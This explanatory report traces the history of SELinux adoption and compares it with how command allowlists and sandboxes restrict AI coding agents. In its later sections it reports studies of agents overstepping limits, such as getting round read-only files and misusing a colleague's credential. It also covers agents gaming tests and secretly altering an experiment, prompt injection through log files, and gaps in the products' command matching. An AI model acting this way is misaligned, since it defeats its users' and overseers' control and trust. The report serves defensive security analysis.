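Participants also had a harder job than most administrators, who run the policy that comes with their distribution and adjust it when something breaks. Administrators can make some of these adjustments with booleans, which switch a function on or off. One boolean's description is "Allow httpd to access nfs file systems", which administrators can understand if they know that NFS shares files over a network. Red Hat's *Configuring SELinux for applications and services with non-standard configurations* notes that they can use booleans "even without any knowledge of SELinux policy writing".

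SELinux booleans and FBAC-LSM's functions both let specialists do the difficult work once, and everyone else relies on their judgment. The specialists' rules don't always restrict a program as tightly as its users might assume. The existing SELinux rules for KSirtet blocked none of the malicious actions in the test, and they had also stopped participants from adding their own rules.

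## How often was SELinux switched off, and where did mandatory policy last?

Most of the evidence on how often SELinux was switched off comes from Fedora, a community distribution that Red Hat sponsors. For one test release in 2004, it fits the claim that most people disabled SELinux, but it does not fit that claim for the releases that followed. Turning off a security policy is the easiest response when the policy is hard to write and breaks programs, and many people believe that most administrators did this with SELinux. In 2009 the Linux developer Lennart Poettering told a Fedora mailing list that SELinux was "one of the first features most people disable", and James Morris, a kernel developer who worked on SELinux, began his reply with "False" (Morris 2009, *What I HATE about F11*).

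### The strict policy in Fedora Core 2

Fedora first tried SELinux in the second test version of Fedora Core 2, in early 2004. The test version used the US National Security Agency's strict policy, which required rules for everything every program did, including programs that no attacker was likely to reach.

Dan Walsh, who worked on SELinux at Red Hat, reported in *What is SELinux targeted policy?* (2004) that Fedora's developers found hundreds of problems in the policy, and that SELinux conflicted with the rest of the system wherever users had customised their machines in unexpected ways. Edge (2004), in *Inside SELinux on Fedora Core 3*, quotes the conclusion in Fedora's FAQ that one strict policy couldn't suit so many different environments, and that managing it on anything but a default installation would take local expertise.

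In *please try SELinux again* (2004), Colin Walters of Red Hat wrote that a high percentage of Fedora developers, who were among those best placed to fix the policy, seemed to have disabled SELinux during the test, and that many other testers probably had too. He based this on conversations at the office rather than a count. One contributor to *Please turn SELinux off by default* objected that the developers hadn't tested SELinux enough, that the documentation was thin, and that there was no configuration tool.

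Nottingham (2004) announced in *Fedora Core 2 and SELinux* on 20 April that the final release would include SELinux but leave it disabled unless the person installing the system asked for it. He wrote that enabling it by default could damage the aims of both projects.

People who had turned SELinux off could easily leave it off after the reason for doing so had gone. If they had disabled it in the boot settings, upgrading kept those settings, so the machine would not use the new policy Fedora had written in the meantime. Walters wrote to ask these people to undo the change.

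### Confining a few services

The new targeted policy was on by default in Fedora Core 3. Under it, most processes run in a domain called `unconfined_t`, where SELinux hardly restricts them and ordinary Unix permissions still apply. A few services have their own domains. For example, when the system starts `named`, which translates internet names into addresses, the process moves from `unconfined_t` to `named_t` and can then do only what the `named_t` rules permit.

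The policy initially covered nine services, including the web server, the time service and the system log. Most of them receive data over a network, and each does much the same work on most machines, so specialists could write its rules once for everybody. Writing the rules still took a lot of work, even for a seemingly simple program like the time service. Edge found that its rules had separate entries for its data file, network port, sockets, source of random numbers and permission to change its own priority.

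Walsh also described a way to exempt a single service. If SELinux stopped the web server from working as intended, the administrator could set a boolean that turned off the server's domain transition. The web server then ran with only ordinary Unix protection, while SELinux still confined the other eight services.

The disadvantage is that everything else on the machine stays unconfined. If dana logs in normally on such a system and runs `less` through sudo, SELinux does not limit her to the error log, because nobody has written a domain for that use of `less`. The share of machines with SELinux enabled therefore doesn't measure how much of each machine SELinux restricts.

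### What Smolt counted

The best-known usage figures come from Smolt, an opt-in program that sent the Fedora project descriptions of users' machines. In February 2008 its website showed SELinux enabled on 162,262 machines, or 46.7 per cent, and disabled on 185,085. One member of the mailing list took this to mean that more people disliked SELinux than liked it.

Walsh (2008), in *SELinux smolt stats*, replied that the figures were misleading. Smolt hadn't collected this setting before Fedora 8, and it counted every machine without an answer as disabled. Morris (2008), in the same thread, had asked for a query limited to Fedora 8, and 94 per cent of those machines had SELinux enabled. Another message in the thread put the share at at least 74 per cent of the 136,719 machines that had reported the setting.

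These figures don't distinguish enforcing from permissive mode, as Morris confirmed. By December Smolt also reported the mode, and Chuck Anderson (2008) posted the results in *SElinux on upgraded machines*.

| Date | Machines covered | SELinux enabled | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2008, headline | 347,347 | 46.7% | Smolt counted missing answers as "disabled" |
| February 2008, Fedora 8 only | Not stated | 94% | Includes permissive mode |
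| December 2008 | 175,385 | 85.5% (75.7% enforcing) | Mode unclear for 8.2% of machines |
| July 2010 | Not stated | 68.9% | Smolt listed a further 18.7% as "Unknown" |

The December count covers about half as many machines as the February headline, so Smolt's developers had presumably changed which reports they included. The rise from 46.7 to 85.5 per cent therefore doesn't show that people turned SELinux back on. The enforcing share may have been a few points higher than 75.7 per cent, because for 8.2 per cent of machines the page listed "targeted", a policy name, instead of a mode.

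Only 3.1 per cent of machines were in permissive mode. Fedora's users started in enforcing mode and had to switch out of it, unlike the people in the Schreuders study who left AppArmor in complain mode.

Smolt's sample was also far from random. Nemoy (2008) thought it covered about a tenth of Fedora use, and Kreuter (2008) warned against treating it as representative. People who volunteer a report might be more likely than others to keep the defaults, or they might be enthusiasts who change everything, and the data don't show which. Kreuter also pointed out that "disabled" did not necessarily mean the owner disliked SELinux. Someone who had turned it off in an earlier release could turn it on again only after waiting for the system to scan the whole disk.

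Poettering doubted Smolt's data because it listed a sound card that had been out of production for about ten years as the most popular model. Morris answered that he had asked for queries on particular Fedora releases and the SELinux data seemed reasonably accurate. He thought the headline figure was still too low because it now included distributions that didn't properly support SELinux.

By July 2010, the share of machines that Smolt recorded as having SELinux enabled had fallen to 68.9 per cent (Sundaram 2010, *Developers of packages please pay attention to selinux labeling*). In the same thread, Gaudreault (2010) noted that 18.7 per cent were marked "Unknown". If Smolt had no reading for these machines, about 85 per cent of the rest had SELinux enabled, almost the same as in December 2008.

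The two were answering Pádraig Brady, who had written "Nobody I know enables SELinux". He suspected that experienced users and developers turned it off because of past trouble, and he enabled it only briefly for testing. Sundaram replied that packagers who don't test in enforcing mode aren't doing a good job, since many users will run their packages in that mode. If enough developers turn SELinux off, users will find the faults before developers do.

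Most of the Fedora machines that reported the setting kept SELinux on, but there seems to be no comparable public count for company servers. An administrator whose commercial database won't start is under more pressure than someone with a Fedora laptop, and may be more willing to disable SELinux. The claim that most administrators switched it off could therefore still be true of some companies.

### A policy that phone owners never see

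SELinux is much harder to avoid on Android, Google's Linux-based phone system. *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (Im, Chen and Wallach, 2018) dates its adoption to 2013. *Characterizing SEAndroid Policies in the Wild* (Reshetova, Bonazzi and colleagues, 2016) reports that Android 4.3 ran SELinux in permissive mode and version 4.4 enforced the rules for some core services. From version 5.0, every process had to run in a confined domain.

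Android's developers wrote a new policy instead of adapting the one for ordinary Linux, partly because they wanted it smaller and simpler. To measure how it grew, Im and colleagues examined 16,100 changes made between January 2012 and August 2018. One rule can cover thousands of cases, so they broke each rule down into "boxes" instead of relying on the number of rules. Each box consists of one type of process, one type of object, one class of object and one permission. Letting the media player read music files, for instance, would be one box.

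In 2013, a Google engineer put every domain into an unconfined group that could do almost anything. This cut the number of rules from about 1,000 to 200 but raised the number of boxes from 214,000 to 2,315,000, so the shorter policy permitted nearly eleven times as much. The engineer wrote that the change would prevent denials and that the rules "will be incrementally tightened to improve security".

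Over about the next year and a half, Google's engineers added specific rules for what programs needed and removed large parts of the unconfined group's access. By Android 6.0, nothing used the group any more. Fedora had also retreated from a policy that covered everything, and the targeted policy that replaced it still left most programs unconfined. Google's engineers had an easier task because they knew which programs Android itself contained and could change them.

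Stagefright, a flaw disclosed in 2015, let an attacker run code in Android's media software through a crafted file. In early 2016 Google then split the media server into several services, each with fewer privileges and none able to write ordinary files. An administrator confining someone else's program usually can't split it up this way.

Phone owners don't have to understand the SELinux policy. When an app asks for the phone's location, the owner grants or refuses permission, and a system service called the location manager checks her answer. SELinux separately stops any other program from reaching the GPS device directly. The phone loads the policy when it starts and doesn't change it while running, whatever apps she installs. Ordinary phones have no setting that turns SELinux off.

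### The cost of covering everything

Android's policy became very large. Im and colleagues calculated that the number of rules and types would double by mid-2020 if the trend up to 2018 continued. The number of boxes was growing faster. In Android 9, five rules accounted for more than 110,000 boxes.

Rules also overlapped. One box, which lets a central system process search directories of system files, came from 23 rules, many of which didn't name that process. To withdraw the permission, an engineer would have to find and change all 23, because any rule they missed would still grant it. The administrator had the same problem with dana's five sudoers entries, on a much smaller scale.

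A large policy isn't necessarily weak. While Google was removing the unconfined group, the policy came to permit less even though the number of rules hardly changed. A phone system can also be less complicated than this. Tizen, another Linux-based system for phones and similar devices, used a simpler form of mandatory access control called Smack, with 2,134 rules in versions 3.0 and 4.0. But Tizen relied more on other mechanisms, and Im and colleagues didn't judge which system was more secure.

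### What the manufacturers added

Google wrote all the important changes to the shared policy, while other companies mostly fixed typos or added simple missing rules. Manufacturers had to write more policy for their own phones, since they add drivers, services and apps that Google's policy doesn't cover. Many manufacturers had little experience with SELinux when Android 5.0 required full enforcement.

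Reshetova and colleagues compared the policies on eight Android 5.0 devices with Google's version. Google's policy had 4,096 allow rules, while the device policies had between 4,748 and 15,921. Google's policy had 33 rules specifically for untrusted apps, the apps users install themselves, while the LG G3's policy had 168.

Some of the additions gave programs more access than they needed. LG ran a preinstalled antivirus app in the same domain as its other system apps. That domain had more than 900 rules, compared with 46 in Google's policy, and every app in it could use the permissions the antivirus app required. In another case, a manufacturer let untrusted apps read kernel settings that could help an attacker. Judging from the rules alone, the researchers suspected that manufacturers were short of time and had generated rules from logged denials, as administrators do with audit2allow.

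Google used `neverallow` rules to limit what manufacturers could add to the policy. Each one names an access that no other rule may permit, and the policy won't compile if a manufacturer's rule permits it. Since Android 5.1, manufacturers haven't been allowed to change Google's set. The check runs before the phone reaches users, when someone who knows the code can still fix the cause. But it covers only the cases Google thought of, which is the usual weakness of a denylist.

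Later work suggests that the problem persisted. *SEPAL* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) collected 595,236 customised rules from 774 system images by 72 manufacturers. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on Google's policy, and it flagged 7,111 different rules that seemed risky or unnecessary. When they broke the rules down into single permissions, more than 12 per cent of the customised permissions were suspect. The share was around 8 per cent for Android 7 and 17.76 per cent for Android 9.

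The model learned what is normal from Google's rules, so it may flag a rule only because a phone has unusual hardware. The researchers acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which rules are too permissive. But they showed that some flagged rules could let an attacker control the screen-lock password or use the camera without asking for permission, and four of the seven manufacturers they contacted confirmed their findings.

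In one of their examples, a storage driver from the chip maker MediaTek had a serious flaw, but Google's policy let only one system service reach the driver. On several devices, manufacturers had added one rule that connected a phone process to another service, and a second that connected that service to the driver. Together, the rules let an attacker reach the flaw through the phone process and then the service.

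Phone owners couldn't switch SELinux off, so when it caused problems, manufacturers loosened the rules. This left more protection than turning it off would have. Yu and colleagues cite a 2017 finding that Google's own policy could block almost half of the kernel bugs in Android 8. A manufacturer's extra rules remove that protection only for the parts of the system they expose.

### Defaults in 2025 and 2026

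SUSE, a German company that sells Linux to businesses, long preferred AppArmor. It wrote in its documentation for SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 12 that the default wouldn't change to SELinux in the near future, as quoted by rahulsundaram (2023) in *Disabling SELinux's runtime disable*.

In February 2025 openSUSE, the community project related to SUSE, made SELinux in enforcing mode the default for new installations of Tumbleweed, its continuously updated distribution. According to *Tumbleweed Adopts SELinux as Default* (DeMaio, 2025), the project expected this to confine more services. Some users with heavily customised AppArmor profiles were worried, but they could still choose AppArmor in the installer. Hu (2025), the SUSE engineer who announced the switch, wrote that existing AppArmor installations would not be migrated.

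SUSE Linux Enterprise Server 16.0 followed in November 2025. It replaced AppArmor with SELinux, again in enforcing mode, and included more than 440 policy modules. SUSE's reasons included finer control and SELinux's use in high-security environments such as Android. On machines that run SAP business software, however, SUSE itself turned enforcement off by setting SELinux to permissive mode.

openSUSE Leap 16.0, which is based on the same code, no longer offers AppArmor during a new installation, although openSUSE explains how to enable it afterwards. According to the release notes, some people need an extra SELinux policy package for the games service Steam. Installing that package is a much smaller exception than putting the whole machine in permissive mode.

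SUSE has since extended the use of SELinux. According to TecAdmin's *SLES 16.1 Released*, version 16.1, dated November 2026, uses it to confine virtual machines by default and also turns on Landlock. openSUSE's *Leap 16.1 Unites Traditional and Immutable Linux in One Release* (2026) describes an optional mode in which system files are read-only and users add software mainly through containers. This should make a policy easier to maintain because the base system varies less between machines, though the mode is not part of SELinux.

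Ubuntu and Debian have stayed with AppArmor. lobachevsky (2025), in *Ubuntu next?*, hoped that the large distributions would finally settle on one system. Casey Schaufler, who maintains Smack, replied that SELinux's very fine controls are often a poor match for the problem. A distribution's default shows only what its developers ship, and nobody has published figures on how many SUSE customers keep the new default.

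### What differed where policy lasted

| | Fedora's strict policy, 2004 | Fedora's targeted policy | Android from version 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | The NSA, with fixes by Fedora's developers | Fedora's developers | Mostly Google, with additions by manufacturers |
| What it confined | The whole system | Nine services at first | Every process |
| How fixed the workload was | Hardly at all | Fairly fixed for each service | System programs fixed, apps grouped into a few domains |
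| Smallest practical exemption | A new rule, which took expertise | One service, by a switch | A new rule in the manufacturer's next build |
| Could the user turn it off? | Yes | Yes | Not through an ordinary setting |
| What people did | Many developers reportedly disabled it | Most machines that reported kept it on | Manufacturers added permissive rules |

Several of these things changed together, so we can't tell from the history how much each one mattered. The two Fedora policies are the easiest to compare because they ran on the same distribution and users could turn off either one. They differed in how much they covered and how easily an administrator could exempt one service. The option to turn SELinux off therefore can't by itself explain why people did so in 2004. But the evidence from that year is anecdotal, and SELinux's tools and documentation also improved before Smolt began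 counting.

Android's policy covers every process, as the strict policy did, but Google and the manufacturers decide which system programs a phone contains. They can't predict which apps its owner will install, so they don't write a policy for each one. Most apps share a domain for untrusted software, and the owner decides whether they can use things like location and the camera through a separate system. The strict policy had no such arrangement for an administrator who installed something unexpected.

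A narrow exemption helps only if people can find it. An administrator who knows only how to disable SELinux will turn all of it off, even when the boolean for the web server would have removed protection from that server alone. Some people do the same with an agent's approval prompts. Administrators also have to remember to undo an exemption. Fedora's testers turned SELinux off because of a policy that its developers replaced within months, but Walters still had to ask the testers to turn it back on.

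## How do agents differ from the users and programs that these systems restricted?

Each of the older systems assumed something about the users or programs it restricted. Sudo's rules suited a colleague who would ask about a command that failed, and SELinux's targeted policy suited servers that do much the same work on every machine. A coding agent, which writes and tests software by running commands, fits neither assumption well.

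| | Who chooses the action | How varied the actions are | Whose authority it uses | What deters misuse | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudo user | A known colleague | A few regular duties | Another account's, usually root's, for the listed commands | The log, and her job | She asks the administrator |
| Restricted-shell guest | A person the administrator may barely know | A few commands | Her own small account's | Little beyond losing the account | She gives up or looks for a way out |
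| Confined server program | Its programmers in advance, or an attacker who has taken it over | Much the same every day | A service account's, sometimes root's | Nothing | It reports an error or stops; an attacker tries something else |
| Coding agent | A model, from the request and whatever else it has read | New commands for each task | Usually its user's, in full | Its training and instructions | It often tries another way |

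### New commands for every task

A log of past behaviour is often a poor guide to what an agent will do next. An agent may search logs in one task and compile a library in the next, and it can often finish a single task in several ways. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran the official solutions to 89 command-line tasks under strict security settings. Fifty still worked, and for another 32 tasks the researchers found a different solution that the settings allowed. A profile recorded from one solution could easily block another, equally legitimate one.

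Learned profiles can work when the agent has fewer choices. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which compares each run with patterns from earlier runs and sends unclear cases to a language model. In two benchmarks it stopped 94.3 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and let 95.1 per cent of legitimate runs through, so it would still interrupt about one legitimate run in twenty. In at least one of those benchmarks, the agents used a fixed set of named tools, which is much easier to profile than a shell. In a shell, an allowlist built from past approvals will probably either keep interrupting people or widen until it allows an interpreter.

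### A deputy that cannot tell who is asking

Someone who lacks permission to do something can sometimes induce a program that has permission to do it for them. Such a program is called a confused deputy. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Android app that lacks permission to read the phone's location but gets the location through the system settings app. Programmers can fix such a deputy by making it check who is behind each request.

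An agent can't make this check reliably. Rashidi explains that a language model processes its user's instructions, web pages and tool output as the same kind of input, and that nothing in its architecture separates instructions from information. Someone can therefore plant instructions in text that the agent will read, and the agent may carry them out with its user's authority. This attack is called indirect prompt injection.

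Suppose dana asks an agent why the website is failing, and it reads the nginx error log. Strangers can write some of the text in that log, because it records parts of the requests they send to the server. Dana would notice that a line was odd, but an agent might treat it as an instruction. Permission to read the log, which looked harmless in her sudoers list, could therefore let an attacker direct the agent using only text, whereas taking over a server normally requires a fault in its code, which its developers can fix.

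In a smart-home test, Ji and colleagues found that a guest who was only allowed to leave messages could get an agent to open the front door, despite a defence trained into its model. The owner needs the command for opening the door, so the administrator can't forbid it. Lists of permitted commands will therefore probably do little against prompt injection. Limits on which files and network addresses the agent can reach will probably do more, because they apply no matter who wrote the instruction.

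### The user's account and the files that tools execute

A sudoers rule adds a few permissions to a limited account. An agent usually starts with all of its user's permissions, including access to saved passwords and other projects, and the command gate then removes some of them. Rashidi cites a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users routinely had to choose between unrestricted file access and constant requests for approval.

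Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had three recent models continue them, while a fourth model simulated both the user and the computer. In one scenario, the computer rejected the user's own credential, but a colleague's valid credential was in a nearby file. The agent misused the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 runs, depending on the model. Some agents never came across it, so the rate among those that did was higher. Ordinary file permissions wouldn't have prevented this, because they restrict which accounts can read a file regardless of whose credential it contains. Moving an agent to an account with less access should reduce the harm even if the agent misjudges its task just as often.

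Coding agents can also write the files that their permitted tools execute. With sudo, an administrator prevents this by making a permitted script read-only for the user, but he can't do that for an agent whose job is to write the program and its tests. If the allowlist includes the project's test command, the agent can put any instructions in a test file and then run them, so allowing that command is about as permissive as allowing dana to run `python3`.

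Agents do interfere with tests. *ImpossibleBench*, a set of programming tasks altered so that no honest solution can pass, measures how often models exploit the tests, for example by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the bug. An allowlist that includes a test command probably restricts an agent little more than one that includes an interpreter, unless something also confines the processes that the tests start.

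### After a refusal

In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the agent had to change a file, but the computer reported that the file was read-only. The agent tried to get round the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 runs, depending on the model. After the researchers added a project instruction not to edit read-only files or change their permissions, two of the models stopped trying completely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 runs.

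In most of the original attempts, the models therefore seem to have been trying to repair what looked like a broken setting, as a helpful colleague might have done. This doesn't explain all of Kimi K3's behaviour, since in one run it acknowledged the rule and then tried to work around it. The computer was simulated, so these figures show what the models attempted, not whether the attempts would have succeeded.

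Davidovich and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and harness under real restrictions, without telling the agents about them. The agents could reach only a limited list of websites, had a mostly read-only file system and could not become root. In a third of the runs with complete records, the restrictions blocked the agent at least once. On the 82 tasks that were still solvable, the success rate fell from 72.5 to 65.1 per cent, but the share of runs that stopped early barely rose, from 2.4 to 2.7 per cent. In most of the additional failures, the agent ran out of time or produced a wrong solution.

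The researchers also read 200 restricted runs on two of the tasks. The extra cost came almost entirely from workarounds, such as building a missing tool from its source code. These workarounds were legitimate because the operating system enforced the policy and the agents found routes that the policy allowed.

The same persistence is a problem when a denylist blocks only one way of doing something. An agent whose command is refused may try a different command with the same effect, without intending to evade the rule. Denylists are therefore likely to fail during ordinary work, even when nobody is attacking the agent.

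### How often agents go beyond the task

Unlike a sudo user, an agent cannot lose a job, so its behaviour depends on its training and instructions. Rashidi's survey cites rates of up to 17.1 per cent for actions that go beyond a harmless request. The figure comes from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested how much a written statement of the task's scope matters.

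In one of the researchers' scenarios, a user asks the agent to tidy a directory that contains rubbish and an old file with the only copy of the company's production credentials. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the old file. The researchers ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with two versions of each prompt that differed only in whether they stated what the user had authorised.

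| Model used in Claude Code | Out-of-scope runs with the statement | Out-of-scope runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The 17.1 per cent represents 13 runs of one model, and it isn't the highest rate in the experiment. In the full benchmark of 500 scenarios, rates ranged from 0.2 to 27.7 per cent. Both the lowest and highest rates depended heavily on the product. Sonnet 4.6 went beyond the task in 27.7 per cent of runs in Claude Code but in 1.1 per cent in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing.

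None of these figures measures how often agents overstep in everyday use. Qu and colleagues turned the permission gates off and kept only scenarios in which a careless agent would do more damage than a cautious one. When they also varied other features of the scenarios at random, removing the statement raised the rate for GLM-4.6 by only 2.6 points. A manual check of 50 runs suggested that about a quarter of the flagged runs were false alarms, all from one type of scenario.

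Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38.33 per cent of these episodes and had gone beyond the stated scope in 10.20 per cent. These percentages are shares of the episodes, not of all sessions, and they leave out anything the developer didn't notice or mention. Some of the constraints were minor, such as a request not to keep asking for confirmation. About 90 per cent of the episodes made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage.

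If instructions take the place of deterrence, whether an agent acts out of scope should depend at least as much on the harness and the task's wording as on the model. Stating the scope should also help most where the agent would otherwise have to guess it.

### Where agents are easier to restrict

A harness can start each task in a fresh copy of the project and discard it afterwards, whereas an administrator can't give dana a new server every morning. Some of the systems in Rashidi's survey save the state of the workspace before the agent acts, and one can restore it within milliseconds. Disposable workspaces should make local mistakes easy to undo but do little about actions whose effects leave the machine, such as sending an email or leaking a password.

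Developers can also replace the shell with purpose-built tools. Rssh's users kept asking for more programs because they had existing software and habits to support, whereas an agent can use a new tool as soon as the harness supplies a description of it. Dana's agent could have a tool that restarts the website, takes no arguments and does nothing else. Judging by git-shell, a few tools like this should restrict an agent more reliably than rules about commands. This approach will get harder to maintain when the work becomes so varied that developers want to add a general shell again.

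A refusal can also include instructions on what to do next. The web server's administrator had to work out the problem from two type names in SELinux's log entry. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a gate that returns the reason for a refusal, with an instruction to choose a safer alternative rather than retry the same operation in another form. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), Claude Code starts asking the user after a set number of refusals in a session. Lim and Neo's results suggest that explaining a rule should prevent most attempts to get round it, but the explanation can't replace enforcement for a model like Kimi K3.

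Finally, a model can help draft the policy. Models are good at translating a description of what a program needs into a policy language, and Rashidi mentions a system that derives permissions from a tool's source code. But someone still has to notice when a draft allows too much, which many participants in the Schreuders study failed to do. Using a model to draft policies should therefore help more with saving time than with removing excess permissions.

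### Mistaken, manipulated and misaligned agents

An agent that deletes the credentials file may be mistaken, manipulated or misaligned. A mistaken agent is trying to do what its user wants but misjudges what that includes. It is like the administrator in Buffalo who forgot he was still root, and it needs similar precautions, such as narrow permissions, confirmation before risky steps and a way to undo those steps. Most of the out-of-scope actions that Qu and colleagues counted were mistakes of this kind.

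A manipulated agent carries out somebody else's instructions. Its counterpart in older systems is a confined server that an attacker has taken over. Ji and colleagues design their defence for manipulated agents and explicitly assume that agents don't overstep unless an adversary prompts them. This assumption is too generous, because overstepping occurred in the read-only file experiment even though nobody had planted any instructions.

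A misaligned agent, which pursues an aim that its user would reject, is closest to Anderson's malicious user with legitimate access. Anthropic describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an experiment, let it appear to succeed and disclosed the change only when asked directly. A command rule offers little protection here because the agent's job requires permission to edit the experiment.

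It isn't always clear whether an agent is mistaken or misaligned. *Instrumental Choices*, a benchmark of legitimate tasks with a shortcut that violates policy, reports adjusted rates of taking the shortcut of 17.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.8 per cent for Qwen 3.5. An agent that takes such a shortcut may still be serving its user's goal. Lim and Neo class Kimi K3's behaviour as overeager for this reason, although in at least one run the model knew it was breaking the user's rule.

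*measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looks for evidence of intent in 8,600 real sessions and tries to exclude honest misunderstandings. It counts a case as severe if the consequences were serious or the conduct was flagrant, for example if the agent's reasoning shows that it disabled a check because the check would have stopped it. In the public part of the data, 1.9 per cent of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission.

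A command gate usually can't distinguish between an agent that is making a mistake, one that is following an attacker's instructions and one that is hiding its own aim, because it receives the same deletion command in all three cases. Clearer instructions should reduce mistakes, but they give no assurance against the other two. In those cases, the damage should depend mainly on which files, credentials and network connections the agent can reach.

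## Which of the old faults recur in agents' command rules?

Most of the old faults recur. Coding agents let users permit or forbid particular commands, much as administrators do in a sudoers file, and the agents' documentation warns that these rules don't reliably confine a program. Coding agents have largely avoided sudo's dependence on rule order, because the main products apply the strictest matching rule wherever it appears.

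### How the products match a command

The table compares Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. The details come from Anthropic's current documentation, OpenAI's *Rules* and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*.

| | Claude Code | Codex | VS Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a rule describes | The text of a command, either exact or with `*` for any text | The first words of a command, in order | A command's name, or a regular expression |
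| Several commands on one line | Splits the line; every part needs permission | Splits simple lines; treats any other line as one command | Splits the line; every part needs a rule that approves it |
| Precedence | Deny, then ask, then allow | Forbidden, then prompt, then allow | `false`, then `true` |
| No rule matches | Asks, unless the command is on a built-in read-only list | A separate approval policy decides | Asks |

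For Claude Code and VS Code, the last row describes only the manual modes. Both also have modes in which a language model reviews requests or everything runs without asking the user. *Run Modes*, from the documentation for the code editor Cursor, recommends running commands on the allowlist at once, running other shell commands in a sandbox where possible, and having a small language model review the rest. A sandbox is an operating-system barrier that limits which files and network addresses a command can reach.

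The same word can have different effects in different products. In Claude Code, an `allow` rule removes the prompt, but if the user has turned on a sandbox, the sandbox normally still limits the command. In Codex, an `allow` rule lets the command run outside the sandbox without a prompt. Cursor has documented the same effect for its allowlist. In VS Code, `false` only makes the editor ask for approval, although it looks like a prohibition.

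A strict rule doesn't always take effect. In some sessions, VS Code approves read-only or sandboxed commands before it checks the user's rules, so a matching `false` rule produces no prompt. Claude Code users can install extensions called mods, and on a personal machine without organisation-managed settings, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. Both behaviours are deliberate, but they make mediation incomplete even within the permission check.

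Giving denials priority also makes exceptions hard to write. If a user denies every `aws` command (the program that controls Amazon's cloud services), Claude Code also refuses the one that lists stored files, and no allow rule can restore it. In its sandbox settings, however, permission to read files overrides a denial, according to the University of Vermont, so users can widen access that an administrator has narrowed.

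### One command under two sets of rules

Suppose dana asks an agent whether her latest change broke the website's tests, and the agent proposes `git status && npm test`. The first part lists the changed files. The second runs the project's tests through npm, the usual package manager for JavaScript. The shell runs the second part only if the first succeeds.

In Claude Code, dana has one rule, `Bash(npm test *)`, and works in manual mode:

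1. Claude Code splits the line at `&&`.
2. It finds `git status` on its built-in list of read-only commands, so that part needs no rule.
3. It compares `npm test` with her rule. The rule matches because an asterisk at the end, after a space, can also stand for nothing.
4. Both parts have permission, so the line runs without a question.

Without the rule, Claude Code would have asked dana. If dana had then chosen not to be asked again, Claude Code would have saved a rule for `npm test`, not for the whole line.

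In Codex, she has two `allow` rules, one for the words `git`, `status` and one for `npm`, `test`. Codex receives the line as a short shell script. The script contains only plain words joined by a simple operator, so Codex splits it, compares each part with the rules and finds that both match. The tests then run outside the sandbox. Small changes to the command lead to different results:

| What the agent proposes | Claude Code | Codex |
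|---|---|---|
| `git status && npm run lint` | Asks, because no rule covers the second part | The approval policy decides |
| `NODE_ENV=test npm test` | Runs, because this variable is on a list of safe ones | Doesn't split the script, so neither rule matches |
| `npm test > results.txt` | Also checks `results.txt` as though the agent were editing it | Doesn't split the script, so neither rule matches |

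If a script contains a variable, a wildcard or a redirection, Codex doesn't interpret it or split it into separate commands. OpenAI calls this conservative, which is right for `allow` rules, since a command that Codex can't analyse gets no automatic permission. It is less cautious for `forbidden` rules, because a rule that forbids one program doesn't match the unsplit script either. The decision then passes to the approval policy, which OpenAI says determines when Codex must ask for approval.

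### Reading the command before the shell does

An agent's gate checks a command before the shell processes it, so the gate's developers have to predict what the shell will do. Rssh's developers had the same difficulty with scp's options, and a shell's language is much larger than that set of options.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code looks for commands inside loops and inside other commands. It removes some harmless wrappers, such as one that sets a time limit, before comparing the rest with the rules. It asks the user about certain wildcards because the shell might expand them into an option that deletes files. If it can't parse a command, or the command is longer than 10,000 characters, it asks the user rather than treating the command as read-only.

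Microsoft acknowledges that VS Code parses zsh and fish commands with the Bash grammar, so it can miss differences between the shells, and that even the Bash grammar may not find every command in a line. It calls automatic approval "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

In many doubtful cases, Claude Code applies allow rules narrowly and deny rules broadly. If a command reaches a file through a symbolic link, for example, an allow rule applies only if it matches both the link and the file, while a deny rule applies if it matches either. When the built-in file tools open an approved file, they also check that its path still leads to the same place. This addresses the time-of-check to time-of-use fault that affected Janus, at least for those tools.

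Argument patterns have hardly improved since sudoers. An asterisk in a Claude Code rule matches spaces, as it does in sudo's argument patterns. The asterisk in `Bash(git * main)` can therefore stand for any git operation and its options, including one that makes git run another program, though the rule may look as if it only permits work on a branch called main. Claude Code warns about such a rule at startup.

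Anthropic warns that "Bash permission patterns that try to constrain command arguments are fragile." In its example, a rule meant to limit a download program to GitHub's website doesn't match ordinary requests that put an option before the address or use an encrypted connection. Anthropic suggests denying download programs and allowing Claude Code's own fetch tool for chosen sites, and adding a sandbox if the restriction has to hold. The fetch tool's rule only has to compare the site's name, much as git-shell only had to check a repository name.

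Codex has no wildcards. According to *Execution Policy Rules in Codex CLI* (2026), it ignores any further arguments once the words in the pattern have matched. This is easy to understand, but a user can't permit one argument and nothing after it.

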